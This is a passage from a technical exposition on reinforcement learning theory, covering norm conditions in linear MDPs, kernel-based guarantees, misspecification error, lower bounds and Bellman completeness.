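| Rewards | Between 0 and 1 | Values then lie between 0 and H, the range in Hoeffding's inequality |
| Feature vectors | Length at most 1 | Size of the net over the feature image, growth of log det Λ |
| Reward parameter θ | Length at most √d | Length of the Q-function's weight vector |
| Transition parameter μ | ∫ g dμ has length at most √d for every g between −1 and 1 | Length of the same weight vector |
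| Smallest eigenvalue of Λ | At least λ > 0 | Size of the bonus matrix, length of the regression weights |

Doubling the range of the values quadruples the number of samples required, whereas doubling the limit R on the weights adds only about 0.7d to the logarithm of the size of the net over value functions.

### The length of the weights

For episodes of H steps, the weight vector of a policy's Q-function is w^π = θ + ∫ V^π dμ, where V^π is the value from the next step onwards. The first term has length at most √d. Since V^π lies between 0 and H, the condition on μ limits the second term to H√d. Jin and colleagues add the two and state the result as

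‖w^π‖ ≤ 2H√d.

The factor 2 is unnecessary. At most H − 1 steps remain after the first, so the sum is at most H√d. With discounting, the same argument gives √d + γ√d/(1−γ) = √d/(1−γ). For the dial at γ = 0.9, this bound is 17.3, and the optimal weights (6.02, 6.23, 7.46) have length 11.4.

The proof of LSVI-UCB also needs this limit on ‖w‖ to control the bias from regularisation. The term λI in Λ shrinks the estimated weights towards zero, which changes the prediction at (x,a) by up to √λ‖w‖ · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The bonus multiplier β must cover this change as well as the noise. With d = H = 10 and λ = 1, the two bias terms total about 126, while β is about 1,070, so ‖w‖ could be several times larger without changing the result much.

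### Total mass is not enough

The definition in Jin and colleagues limits only the length of μ(S), the vector of masses that the d measures assign to the whole state space S. Their proof concludes that ∫ V dμ has length at most H√d. This is correct for non-negative measures, because the integral of V against μᵢ is at most H times the mass of μᵢ. But the definition allows signed measures, whose positive and negative parts can cancel in the total mass and still give a large integral.

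A switch with two positions is enough for a counterexample. The agent chooses the next position at every step and collects a reward of 1 while the switch is on. Let x be 1 for on and 0 for off, and take

φ(x,a) = (0.7, 0.7x, ±0.0005),

with a plus sign if the agent chooses "on". Let μ₁ be the fair coin-toss distribution over the two positions divided by 0.7, let μ₂ be zero, and let μ₃ put +1,000 on "on" and −1,000 on "off". With θ = (0, 1/0.7, 0), this is a valid linear MDP. The features are shorter than 1, and both θ and the vector of total masses have length 1.43, below √3 ≈ 1.73. All the stated conditions hold.

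With γ = 0.9, the policy that never changes the switch has value 10 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. The third weight is therefore 0.9 · 1,000 · 10 = 9,000, far above the supposed limit of 17.3. We can make the weight as large as we like by shrinking the third feature further and enlarging μ₃ to match.

The error affects the planner too. Suppose it estimates the averages of this value function by regression with λ = 1, using a million samples spread evenly over the four state-action pairs. The squares of the third feature add up to only 0.25, so regularisation shrinks the third weight to a fifth of its true size. The planner estimates averages of about 6 and 4, when the true ones are 10 and 0. Each estimate is off by about 4, but a bonus with β = dH = 30 would allow for an error of only about 0.04.

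Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the condition in the form the proof needs, which bounds ∫ g dμ for every g between −1 and 1. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (2021) states the consequence that the weight vector of PV has length at most √d for any V between 0 and 1.

The corrected condition also limits the total variation of each μᵢ, which is the mass of its positive part plus that of its negative part, to √d. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (2023) proves this by setting g to 1 where μᵢ is positive and −1 where it is negative. For the switch, the total variation of μ₃ is 2,000. *Low-Rank MDPs with Continuous Action Spaces* (2023) uses a slightly stronger condition, which limits the integral of the length of μ's density vector. If all coordinates are non-negative,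 that integral is at most d.

### What rescaling can and cannot do

If we multiply every feature vector by a constant c and divide θ and μ by c, the MDP stays the same. We can therefore scale any bounded features to length at most 1 "without loss of generality", but this also rescales the parameters. A theorem that assumes only that the features have length at most 1 must include the length of the parameters in its error bound.

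Rescaling the features by a constant is not enough to limit both lengths at once. In *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2020) note that Jin and colleagues do not justify their claim of "without loss of generality", and supply a proof. For any bounded features that span all d dimensions, they find an invertible matrix A such that every Aφ(x,a) has length at most 1. In the new coordinates, every linear function F of the features has a weight vector of length at most √d times the largest value of |F|.

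The proof takes the smallest ellipsoid around the feature vectors and their negatives, and chooses A to turn it into the unit ball. A classical theorem then gives points u₁, …, u_m where the transformed set touches the sphere, and positive weights cᵢ with Σcᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ = I. Taking the trace of both sides shows that the weights add up to d. If F has the weight vector z in the new coordinates, then

‖z‖² = Σ cᵢ⟨uᵢ, z⟩² ≤ d · max F².

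Applying this to F = PV gives the strong form of the condition on μ, including for signed measures. Wei and colleagues use the same total-mass shortcut in their main proofs, and their lemma corrects it. Applying the lemma to F = Q^π gives ‖w^π‖ ≤ H√d in one step.

For the switch, the transformation enlarges the third feature from 0.0005 to 0.58. The weight vector of PV in the example then has length 12.2, within the limit of 17.3, and a million samples easily outweigh λ. The planner must apply the transformation before the regression, because regularisation penalises all directions equally and its effect therefore depends on the coordinates. Finding A is equivalent to finding a G-optimal design with shares cᵢ/d, so it is just as hard when the state space is continuous.

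If a bound W on the weights is known, the planner can instead lower λ to about 1/W², which keeps the bias small in the original coordinates. The determinant bound d log(1 + k/λ) then grows only logarithmically in W. The proof needs a small change because the step that sums the bonuses uses λ ≥ 1.

The condition becomes hard to check when a neural network learns φ and μ because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it involves an integral over all states for every possible g. They therefore write the transition density as ⟨φ(x,a), μ(y)⟩p(y), where p is a fixed probability distribution over next states. It is then enough for μ(y) to have length at most √d at every y, because multiplying these vectors by g(y), which lies between −1 and 1, and averaging them under p cannot produce a vector longer than √d.

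### The smallest eigenvalue

Without regularisation, Λ has no inverse until the data span all d directions. The term λI keeps every eigenvalue of Λ at or above λ, so the bonus matrix β²Λ⁻¹ has norm at most β²/λ and its possible values have a finite net.

The same term limits the regression weights. For a unit vector v, the estimate ⟨v, ŵ⟩ is a sum over at most k past samples, each with a target of at most 2H. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by

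2H · √(k · vᵀΛ⁻¹v) · √(Σφ_τᵀΛ⁻¹φ_τ) ≤ 2H√(dk/λ),

because vᵀΛ⁻¹v ≤ 1/λ and the last sum is at most d. With d = H = 10, k = 10,000 and λ = 1, the limit is about 6,300, a hundred times the limit of 63 for the true weights. This is harmless here, since using 63 instead would reduce the log size of the weight net only from 147 to 101, and the bonus matrix contributes far more.

### Heavy-tailed noise

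If V lies between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality applies however widely the next states are spread. Heavy tails matter when the planner has to estimate rewards from noisy observations. The self-normalised inequality covers noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, but it doesn't cover the case where we know only a limit v on the mean square of each observation.

Chebyshev's inequality then gives an error of √(v/(nδ)) for one sample mean. A union bound over N net points replaces δ by δ/N, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to N rather than log N. Since N is exponential in d, this would defeat the purpose of the net.

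Truncating the observations restores the logarithmic dependence on N. Replacing every observation larger than b in absolute value by zero shifts the mean by at most v/b, and Bernstein's inequality controls the remaining noise, which is now bounded. With L = log(2N/δ) and b = √(vn/L), the total error is at most about 3.1√(vL/n) at all N points. For δ = 0.01 and the 8.1 million points counted earlier for the unit ball in three dimensions, Chebyshev's inequality would require about four million times as many samples for the same error.

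### Unbounded state spaces

An unbounded state space is not a problem in a linear MDP as long as the feature vectors stay in the unit ball, but it is in the Gaussian-process model of Flynn and colleagues, where noise can carry the state arbitrarily far. Their guarantee depends on the information gain, which measures how much T observations reveal about the dynamics. For observations with kernel matrix K and noise of standard deviation s, the information gain is ½ log det(I + K/s²).

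Under the usual kernels, function values at distant points are almost independent, so on an unbounded space every observation can provide almost entirely new information. Flynn and colleagues calculate that the largest possible information gain in this case is (T/2) log(1 + 1/s²). Their regret bound is of order H√(γ_T T), where γ_T is the expected information gain. If γ_T grew in proportion to T, the bound would too, making it vacuous.

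They avoid this by constructing the slowly growing ball mentioned earlier, one step of the episode at a time. The first state is Gaussian noise, so with high probability it lies in some ball. Over that ball and a bounded set of actions, a tail inequality bounds the random dynamics function. Adding the next noise term gives a slightly larger ball for the second state, and so on for H steps.

The theorem also requires the reward to be known and bounded over the unbounded space, and the actions to lie in a ball. The guarantee holds on average over dynamics drawn from the prior, so it doesn't cover every fixed environment.

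### Infinitely many features

Gaussian processes are kernel methods, which use features only through inner products k(z,z′) = ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩ between state-action pairs. The number of features can then be infinite, in which case the unit ball's covering bound of d log(3/η) fails. The coordinate vectors e₁, e₂, … all lie in the unit ball at distance √2 from one another, so a ball of radius below 0.7 contains at most one of them, and no finite number of such balls can cover the unit ball.

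The feature image may still have a small net, because a continuous kernel maps a bounded region of states to a compact set. The value functions are harder to cover, since their weight vectors can lie anywhere in a ball. The lemma of Wei and colleagues doesn't help when √d is infinite, so kernel theorems have to assume a bound on the weights of PV.

They also assume that later features matter less and less. A kernel has eigenvalues σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the j-th feature is typically of size √σⱼ. *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines polynomial decay with exponent p > 1 as σⱼ ≤ Cj^(−p) for all j. Under this condition, the part of a feature vector beyond its first D coordinates has length of order D^(−(p−1)/2). Dropping that part changes every function in the unit ball by at most that length, so about D = η^(−2/(p−1)) coordinates suffice at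 resolution η. *Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds* (2023) uses this kind of projection onto the first D coordinates to cover both the functions and the bonuses, and the bonuses require a D × D matrix.

The table gives the resulting orders of the metric entropy, without constants.

| Eigenvalues | Coordinates D | Entropy of the functions | Entropy of the bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
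| Only d are non-zero | d | d log(1/η) | d² log(1/η) |
| Exponential decay, exp(−jᵃ) | (log(1/η))^(1/a) | (log(1/η))^(1+1/a) | (log(1/η))^(1+2/a) |
| Polynomial decay, j^(−p) | η^(−2/(p−1)) | η^(−2/(p−1)) log(1/η) | η^(−4/(p−1)) log(1/η) |

Exponential decay is almost as good as a finite dimension. Under polynomial decay, a fine net can require a large D. At η = 0.01, D is about 10 for p = 5 but 10,000 for p = 2, which gives the bonus matrix 100 million entries.

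Polynomial decay also affects the choice of β. *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which analyses value iteration under all three kinds of decay, notes that β must exceed an uncertainty that depends on β through the covering number. In d dimensions this dependence is harmless, because β appears only inside a logarithm. Under polynomial decay, the entropy of the bonuses grows like β^(4/(p−1)), and β² can outgrow it only if p > 3. The paper prints the polynomial condition as a lower bound on the eigenvalues, which must be a slip, because only an upper bound limits the size of a cover.

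### How far kernel guarantees reach

The information gain replaces the dimension in the regret. The first D coordinates contribute about D log T to the gain, and the others contribute at most about T·D^(1−p). Choosing D to balance these two terms gives a gain of order T^(1/p), up to logarithmic factors.

For the widely used Matérn kernels with smoothness ν on k input variables, p = 1 + 2ν/k, so the decay slows as the number of inputs grows. With ν = 5/2 and twenty inputs, p is 1.25 and the information gain is of order T^0.8. A regret bound proportional to the gain times √T then grows like T^1.3, which is faster than T and makes the bound useless. The bound of Flynn and colleagues uses the square root of the gain instead, so it grows like T^0.9. Even then, halving the bound on regret per step takes about a thousand times as many steps.

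*An $L^2$ Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (2021) notes that an earlier regret bound under polynomial eigenvalue decay is trivial unless p exceeds the number of inputs plus 2. For a Matérn kernel with twenty inputs, this would require ν above 210. The paper's algorithm needs no assumption on the eigenvalues and reaches a policy loss of order H³A^(1/4)n^(−1/4) from Hn samples, where A is the number of actions. Halving that loss takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times as many in a finite-dimensional linear MDP.

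*Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds* divides the domain into small cubes, where the eigenvalues are smaller, and proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes even for rough Matérn kernels. *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives a no-regret guarantee for an agent that acts indefinitely without discounting future rewards.

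Some papers, including *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), use "kernel" to mean a rule that averages nearby samples. The regret bound in that paper assumes smoothness instead of linearity, and it has the covering number of the state space as a factor, as the bound for a grid does.

Kernel guarantees for reinforcement learning generally assume that the averages PV belong to the chosen function class. Steier's open problems include proving such guarantees under conditions that a planner can verify from data.

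## Checking that the features fit the environment

A planner can often verify boundedness by inspecting the features, and a change of coordinates fixes most failures. Linearity is harder to check because it concerns the unknown transition law. Many familiar systems violate it, and the resulting error does not shrink with more samples.

### Which systems are linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, every next-state distribution P(·|x,a) is a linear combination of the same d measures μ₁, …, μ_d, so among any d + 1 of these distributions, at least one is a linear combination of the others. Many environments fail this condition, and no d-dimensional feature map can make them linear MDPs.

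In a deterministic environment, action a in state x always leads to the same state f(x,a), so the next-state distribution is a point mass. Point masses at different states are linearly independent, because a combination that is zero on every set must be zero on each single state. A deterministic environment with more than d distinct next states is therefore not a linear MDP in d dimensions. A robot arm that moves exactly to the commanded joint angles has a continuum of next states, so no finite number of features can make it a linear MDP.

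Adding Gaussian noise does not help. Suppose the next state y is normally distributed with mean m(x,a) and a fixed standard deviation σ. Its density is exp(−y²/(2σ²)) times a multiple of exp(my/σ²). If a linear combination of such densities with distinct means were zero, a linear combination of the exponentials exp(my/σ²) would be zero too. As y grows, the exponential with the largest mean outgrows the others, so its coefficient must be zero, and repeating the argument eliminates the rest. Densities with distinct means are therefore linearly independent, so a linear MDP with this kind of noise can have at most d distinct means.

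Such a system can still be close to linear. Suppose the means m lie between 0 and 1 and σ = 1/2. The first ten terms of the density's expansion in powers of m − 1/2 approximate every next-state distribution to within about 0.0003 in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set. With five terms, the error is about 0.05. When σ = 0.1, the expansion needs about 80 terms to match the accuracy of ten terms at σ = 1/2, so precise motion requires many more features than noisy motion.

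Mixtures of d fixed distributions, like the dial's, qualify if the planner knows the mixing weights. Once the environment has picked one of the d distributions, the next state does not depend on the present state or action, so it carries at most log₂ d bits of information about them, which is about 1.6 bits for the dial. An environment that preserves a position to three decimal places transmits about 10 bits per step, so the mixture would need roughly a thousand distributions.

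Jin and colleagues note that the proof for LSVI-UCB needs (PV)(x,a) to be linear in φ only for the functions V that the algorithm can produce, which is slightly weaker than requiring a linear transition law. They also show that this relaxation gains nothing if the state set is finite, every state has two actions with different feature vectors, and the Bellman update for every policy turns every linear function into a linear function, because the transition law must then be linear.

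To prove this, fix a state x₀ and choose a linear function Q whose values at two actions in x₀ differ by 1. Take two policies that agree everywhere except at x₀, where they choose these two actions. Their updates of Q differ by P(x₀|x,a). Both updates are linear in φ, so this probability is too. Since x₀ was arbitrary, the same holds for every state.

### How a misfit spreads

Suppose that V lies between 0 and 1 and that its averages are only approximately linear:

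(PV)(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ + Δ(x,a), with |Δ(x,a)| ≤ ζ.

To isolate the effect of the misfit Δ, let the planner know the averages exactly at the core pairs of a G-optimal design. In the regression, the misfit then acts like any other error at those pairs, so the earlier bound for a core set limits its effect at a feature vector v to

ζ √(vᵀG⁻¹v) ≤ ζ√d.

The state-action pair being predicted also has a misfit of up to ζ, so the total error from misfit is at most ζ(1 + √d). More data do not lower this bound, because they reduce only the sampling noise.

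For the dial, interpolation from u = 0, 1/2 and 1 gives a factor of 1.25 instead of √3. If the misfits at these settings are ζ, ζ and −ζ, the interpolated value at u = 1/4 is off by (3/8)ζ + (3/4)ζ + (1/8)ζ = 1.25ζ. If the true average at u = 1/4 also deviates from the linear model by ζ in the opposite direction, the total error there is 2.25ζ. A misfit of 0.05 can therefore cause an error of about 0.11, however many samples the planner draws per setting.

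Sampling more settings can help a little. Lattimore and colleagues define λ_q as the smallest possible amplification when the planner tests q feature vectors, and show that no method with q tests can guarantee an error below ζ(1 + λ_q). Because λ_q is at least 1, no number of tests can rule out an error of 2ζ at some untested setting. For the dial, λ₃ is 1.25, so no method with three tests can guarantee a smaller error than interpolation from three settings.

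Misfit affects the average error less than the maximum error. Lattimore and colleagues point out that when test points come from the same distribution as the data, the misfit adds only order ζ² to the mean squared error, with no factor of d. We can't rely on this in planning because the greedy policy may visit states that were rare in the data.

The misfit then passes through the same two stages as any other estimation error. Lattimore and colleagues analyse approximate policy iteration on a core set for discounted problems in which every policy's Q-function is within ε₀ of linear. With about d/(ε₀²(1−γ)⁴) samples, the resulting policy loses at most order ε₀√d/(1−γ)² from any state. They believe the factor 1/(1−γ)² cannot be improved. If the rewards and transitions are within ζ of linear, the Q-functions are within ζ/(1−γ), so the loss is at most order ζ√d/(1−γ)³. With d = 100 and γ = 0.9,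 this is 10,000ζ before constants. Guaranteeing a loss below 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, would require ζ of about 0.0001.

### Exploration with a misspecified model

Jin and colleagues call an MDP ζ-approximately linear if, at every state and action, the transition law is within ζ of a linear one in total variation distance and the reward is within ζ of a linear function. Under this condition they run LSVI-UCB with a bonus multiplier that grows with the episode number k:

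β_k of order H(d + ζ√(kd)), up to logarithms.

The regret over T steps is then of order

√(d³H³T) + ζdHT.

The second term grows in proportion to T because the misfit causes a loss in every episode. The term is ζdH² per episode, or 1,000ζ when d = H = 10. Since no policy can lose more than 10 in an episode of this length, the guarantee is vacuous unless ζ is below 0.01. With ζ = 0.001, the misfit term is 1 per episode and exceeds the statistical term after about ten million episodes. The agent also has to know ζ, or an upper bound on it, to set the bonus.

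The term ζ√(kd) in the bonus allows for k past samples with misfits of up to ζH that all point the same way. A sharper estimate is available. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ |φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_τ| ≤ √k · √( Σ (φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_τ)² ) ≤ √k · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

so a multiplier containing ζH√k already covers the misfit. Summing the bonuses as before then gives extra regret of order ζ√d·HT, in line with the factor √d for a simulator. For one-step problems, Lattimore and colleagues also refine this bonus using the data, and their algorithm for a fixed set of actions loses about ζ√d per step.

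### Are good features enough?

These upper bounds become useless when ζ√d is large, which raises the question of whether a better algorithm could avoid the factor √d. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) answered no in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, and their result at first seemed to rule out learning with approximate features.

The example is a binary tree. The agent chooses left or right at each level, transitions and rewards are deterministic, and exactly one leaf gives a reward of 1. The agent is given the whole tree and may query any state, so it only has to find the rewarding leaf. A tree with 20 levels of choices has about a million leaves, so without further information an agent needs about half a million trials on average.

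The features are unit vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another. Random vectors have this property, and about 8 log(n)/δ² dimensions are enough for n vectors with inner products of at most δ. With a million leaves and δ = 0.1, this is about 11,000 dimensions. For any policy, at most one state-action pair on each level has a non-zero Q-value. Multiplying that pair's feature vector by its Q-value gives a weight vector that predicts every Q-value on the level to within δ. The features can therefore represent every policy's Q-function well, but they contain no information about where the reward is.

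The theorem states that an algorithm needs at least order

min( number of states, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) )

episodes to find a policy within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9. The construction requires δ to be at least of order √(H/d). A second theorem gives the same bound when each individual transition probability is within δ of a linear function. This does not contradict the positive result of Jin and colleagues, who require closeness in total variation distance. Errors of 0.1 in each of a million probabilities can add up to an enormous error in the average of a value function.

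Van Roy and Dong (2019) replied in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* with an upper bound for the one-step problem at the core of the example. In this problem, an agent chooses among finitely many actions and observes their rewards without noise. Some weight vector of length at most 1 predicts every reward to within ε₀. If ε₀√d is at most 1/100, the agent can find an action within 1/4 of the best in at most 3d log(1 + 1/(dε₀²)) trials. For d = 100 and ε₀ = 0.001, this is about 2,800 trials, however many actions there are. The hard example with n actions requires ε₀√d to be at least √(8 log n), or 10.5 for a million actions.

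Van Roy and Dong conclude that the features in the hard example are uninformative. Anyone can generate such features without knowing the rewards, so the error they achieve is not evidence that they will help. A small set of features can achieve a small error only if the features depend on the rewards.

Lattimore and colleagues made the trade-off nearly exact, again for noiseless one-step problems. For some feature maps, finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

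½ exp( (d−1)/8 · (ε₀/δ)² )

queries. If δ exceeds 2ε₀(1 + √(2d)), however, querying the small core set of a near-optimal design is enough for every feature map. With d = 1,000, an agent that accepts an error of 92ε₀ needs only that core set's 7,700 queries, while one that insists on 2ε₀ may need 18 trillion. The lower and upper bounds are therefore compatible, and approximate features are enough if the user can accept an error larger than the misfit by a factor of order √d. A later version of the paper by Du and colleagues agrees that the two replies show its dependence on δ and d to be tight.

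### When only the optimal values are linear

The tree example relies on features that don't fit the environment. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) studied planning when Q⋆ is exactly linear in d known features. The planner has a simulator for any state and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the planner only has to return a good action at a given state. They proved that the planner may still need at least min(e^(Ω(d)), Ω(2^H)) queries, or e^(Ω(d)) in discounted problems, where Ω hides a constant factor.

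Each state in their construction offers a very large number of actions with almost perpendicular feature vectors. One of these vectors is also the unknown weight vector, so one action per state is better than the rest. At the last step, its advantage is exponentially small, and random rewards hide it. The advantage grows towards the start of the episode, where choosing the wrong action loses a lot of reward. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) later extended the lower bound to problems with few actions, as its title indicates.

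The number of samples that least-squares value iteration needs can grow exponentially with H because errors can grow at each step. If the estimate for step h+1 is off by e, the regression targets for step h are off by up to e as well. These errors need not be linear, so extrapolation from the core pairs can enlarge them to e√d. Over H steps the factor becomes d^(H/2), and compensating for it takes a number of samples proportional to d^H. This agrees with the upper bound of Weisz and colleagues, who show that about H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² queries are enough. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3 million queries for H = 2 and 10¹⁸ for H = 10.

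The same calculation explains why anchors help. If every feature vector is a convex combination of the sampled ones, the factor per step is 1 instead of √d, so the combined factor does not grow exponentially with the number of steps. Weisz and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Shariff and Szepesvári that gives polynomial bounds under this condition while assuming only that Q⋆ is linear. For interpolation on the dial, the factor over ten steps would be 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9, compared with 3⁵ = 243 from the general bound.

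The lower bound also requires noise. If rewards and transitions are deterministic and Q⋆ is linear, an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy from 2013 acts suboptimally in at most d episodes. A large gap between the best action and the others also helps, but only with a simulator. Du and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for that case. For agents that must explore, the 2021 paper on problems with a constant suboptimality gap proves an exponential lower bound.

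### Conditions between the two extremes

Two conditions are weaker than a linear MDP but stronger than a linear Q⋆. One requires the Q-function of every policy to be linear. The other, Bellman completeness, requires the value iteration update to map every linear function to a linear function. Completeness implies that Q⋆ is linear, because H updates starting from the zero function produce Q⋆.

Neither condition implies the other. If all rewards are zero, every Q-function is zero and hence linear, but the update of some other linear function may not be linear. Conversely, if the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the cost is quadratic, value iteration keeps its functions quadratic, so the relevant updates stay linear in quadratic features. However, a policy that depends irregularly on the state can have a Q-function that is not quadratic. *End-to-End Efficient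 RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) lists this control problem among the cases that completeness covers. The problem need not be a linear MDP, because its transitions can be deterministic with infinitely many possible next states.

Under completeness, the regression targets have exactly linear averages, so the factor of √d per step disappears. Each step adds only statistical error and does not amplify errors from later steps. Jamieson shows that, with a simulator, a number of samples polynomial in d, H and 1/ε is then enough.

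The table shows what is achievable when each condition holds exactly. "Polynomial" means that the number of samples is polynomial in d, the horizon and 1/ε.

| Condition | With a simulator | Exploring without one |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy linear, with a margin | Exponential in the worst case | Exponential in the worst case |
| Q⋆ linear | Exponential in the worst case | Exponential in the worst case |
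| Q⋆ linear, everything deterministic | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Q-functions of all policies linear | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Bellman completeness | Polynomial | Polynomial, but no efficient algorithm known in general |
| Linear MDP | Polynomial | Polynomial, with an efficient algorithm |

The first row comes from a variant of the binary tree. Du and colleagues show that even if a linear rule picks the best action in every state with a clear margin, finding a policy within 1/4 of the optimum can take min(2^H, 2^d) episodes, up to a constant. A linear policy gives the agent far less information than a linear Q-function. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (2023) covers exploration when all policies have linear Q-functions. According to its full title, this problem is no harder than a linear MDP if the agent learns what to ignore.

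Mhammedi and colleagues explain that exploration under completeness is possible with polynomially many samples, but that the algorithms that achieve this have to solve intractable optimisation problems. Jamieson, by contrast, describes completeness as insufficient for exploration. The exploration bonus of LSVI-UCB does not help, because it is not linear in φ and completeness guarantees nothing about the update of a non-linear function. A linear MDP avoids this problem because the average of any bounded function over next states is linear in φ.

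### The 2026 result for deterministic transitions

Mhammedi and colleagues give an algorithm for Bellman-complete problems with deterministic transitions but random rewards and initial states. Its running time and number of samples are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. It needs no further computational assumption when the set of actions is finite. For a large or infinite set, the algorithm, like LSVI-UCB, needs a routine that finds the action with the largest ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩ in a given state.

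The algorithm works through the steps of an episode in order. At each step it looks for a small set of policies such that every other policy's expected feature vector is approximately a combination of theirs with bounded coefficients. Data from these policies then cover every relevant direction in feature space. Before planning, the algorithm estimates the weights of the immediate rewards, which turns the problem into one with known rewards. This removes the need for a bound on the weight vectors of the Q-functions, which earlier methods required even though these vectors can grow without limit in a complete problem.

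Earlier algorithms had other restrictions. Golowich and Moitra's 2024 algorithm handles random transitions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of actions. The 2025 algorithm by Wu and others handles deterministic transitions but has to maximise a linear function over the feature vectors of all states.

The hard problems that Weisz and colleagues construct also have deterministic transitions and random rewards. Polynomial learning is possible for such problems under completeness but not under a linear Q⋆ alone, so the difficulty in their construction comes from updates that leave the linear class.

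The reward condition is easier to relax than the transition condition. Zhang and colleagues study treatment records for multiple sclerosis. They keep the transitions linear but let the mean reward be g(⟨φ_r(x,a), θ⟩) for a known function g, such as a logistic curve for a reward between 0 and 1. The update of any bounded V is then this reward term plus a linear term. The class of all such sums is Bellman complete, so the non-linear reward adds no misfit.

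### Learned features

When no suitable features are known, a planner can try to construct them. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, do this for discounted problems with a known model and costs in place of rewards. They start with a few basis functions and use linear programming to find the combination V with the largest weighted average over states, subject to V ≤ TV in every state. Here T is one round of value iteration. Any V that satisfies this constraint is a lower bound on the optimal cost. They then add TV to the basis and repeat.

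The enlarged basis contains TV, which also satisfies the constraint and is at least as large as V everywhere. Each round therefore reduces the weighted error until V equals TV, and then V is the optimal value function. Fathi and Lee prove convergence for finite state sets when the program includes the constraint for every state and action. For larger problems they sample the constraints. Each round still improves the solution on the sample, but V may exceed the optimal cost at other states, and convergence to the optimum is no longer guaranteed.

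These features fit only the optimal value function, and the transition law need not be linear in them. They therefore do not justify using the sample sizes derived for linear MDPs. This matters less when the model is known, because there is no transition law to estimate.

Features from the last layer of a neural network raise a different problem because they are often numerous. With d = 4,096, the factor √d is 64, so a misfit of 0.01 at the core pairs can become 0.64 elsewhere. Du and colleagues similarly note that for large networks, d can be high enough that their lower bound applies even when the approximation error is small.

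Learned features also depend on the data, while the concentration bounds assume a fixed φ. Using one part of the data to learn the features and another to estimate the weights solves this. If the features are chosen from N candidate maps, a union bound over the candidates also works, and it adds log N to the logarithmic term, or about 7 for a thousand candidates. Neither method reduces the misfit between the features and the environment, which Anand and colleagues' guarantee for many agents includes as a separate term.

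### Testing the fit on held-out data

The natural quantity to test is the Bellman residual. For estimated Q-functions Q̂₁, …, Q̂_H it is

Δ_h(x,a) = Q̂_h(x,a) − ( r_h(x,a) + average of max_b Q̂_{h+1}(y,b) over the true next state y ).

Jamieson proves that the greedy policy loses at most twice the sum over h of the largest |Δ_h|. Steier suggests using regularised regression to fit value functions to data from a random policy, then checking the residuals on held-out data. If the residuals grow with the horizon, the linear class is misspecified and the planner needs richer features.

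A single held-out transition does not reveal the residual, because it gives one random next state instead of the average. The mean squared prediction error is the mean of Δ² plus the variance of the target. For the dial at γ = 0.5, the target's standard deviation is at most half of 0.24, or 0.12, so its variance is at most 0.0144. At that variance, a residual of 0.01 raises the mean squared error only to 0.0145. With a simulator, the planner can draw two independent next states from each state-action pair and multiply the two prediction errors. The noise then cancels on average and leaves the mean of Δ². Recorded data rarely contain the two transitions from the same state and action that this method requires.

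A simulator also allows a direct test of linear transitions. The dial's feature vector at u = 1/4 is 3/8 of the vector at u = 0, plus 3/4 of the vector at u = 1/2, minus 1/8 of the vector at u = 1. If the model is right, the distribution function of the next position at u = 1/4 must be the same combination of the other three. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest error of an empirical distribution function from n draws by √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100,000 draws at each of the four settings, all four empirical distribution functions are within 0.0051 of the true ones with probability at least 95%. A discrepancy above (1 + 3/8 + 3/4 + 1/8) · 0.0051 ≈ 0.011 refutes linearity. A smaller one shows only that any misfit at this setting is small. It doesn't rule out a large misfit between the tested settings unless the transition law varies smoothly.

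Testing completeness is harder because it concerns every linear function, not only those that value iteration produced. In principle, the planner could test a net of value functions and extend the result to the others. For the dial at resolution 0.01, the earlier bound gives a net of about 64 billion functions. The planner would have to test each one, even though a proof uses only the logarithm of their number. Steier notes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice.

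Measuring the average residual accurately can still fail to reveal the problem. In the binary tree with 20 choices, a random policy reaches the rewarding leaf about once in a million episodes, so there is a 91% chance that 100,000 episodes contain no reward. The regression then estimates every value as zero, and the held-out residuals are exactly zero, even though the resulting policy is no better than choosing at random.

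Jamieson's proof shows which part of the loss a planner can test. Write V̂ for the estimated value at the start and π̂ for the greedy policy. The loss is the sum of two differences:

V̂ − V^π̂ = expected sum of Δ_h along the path of π̂,

V⋆ − V̂ ≤ expected sum of −Δ_h along the path of the optimal policy.

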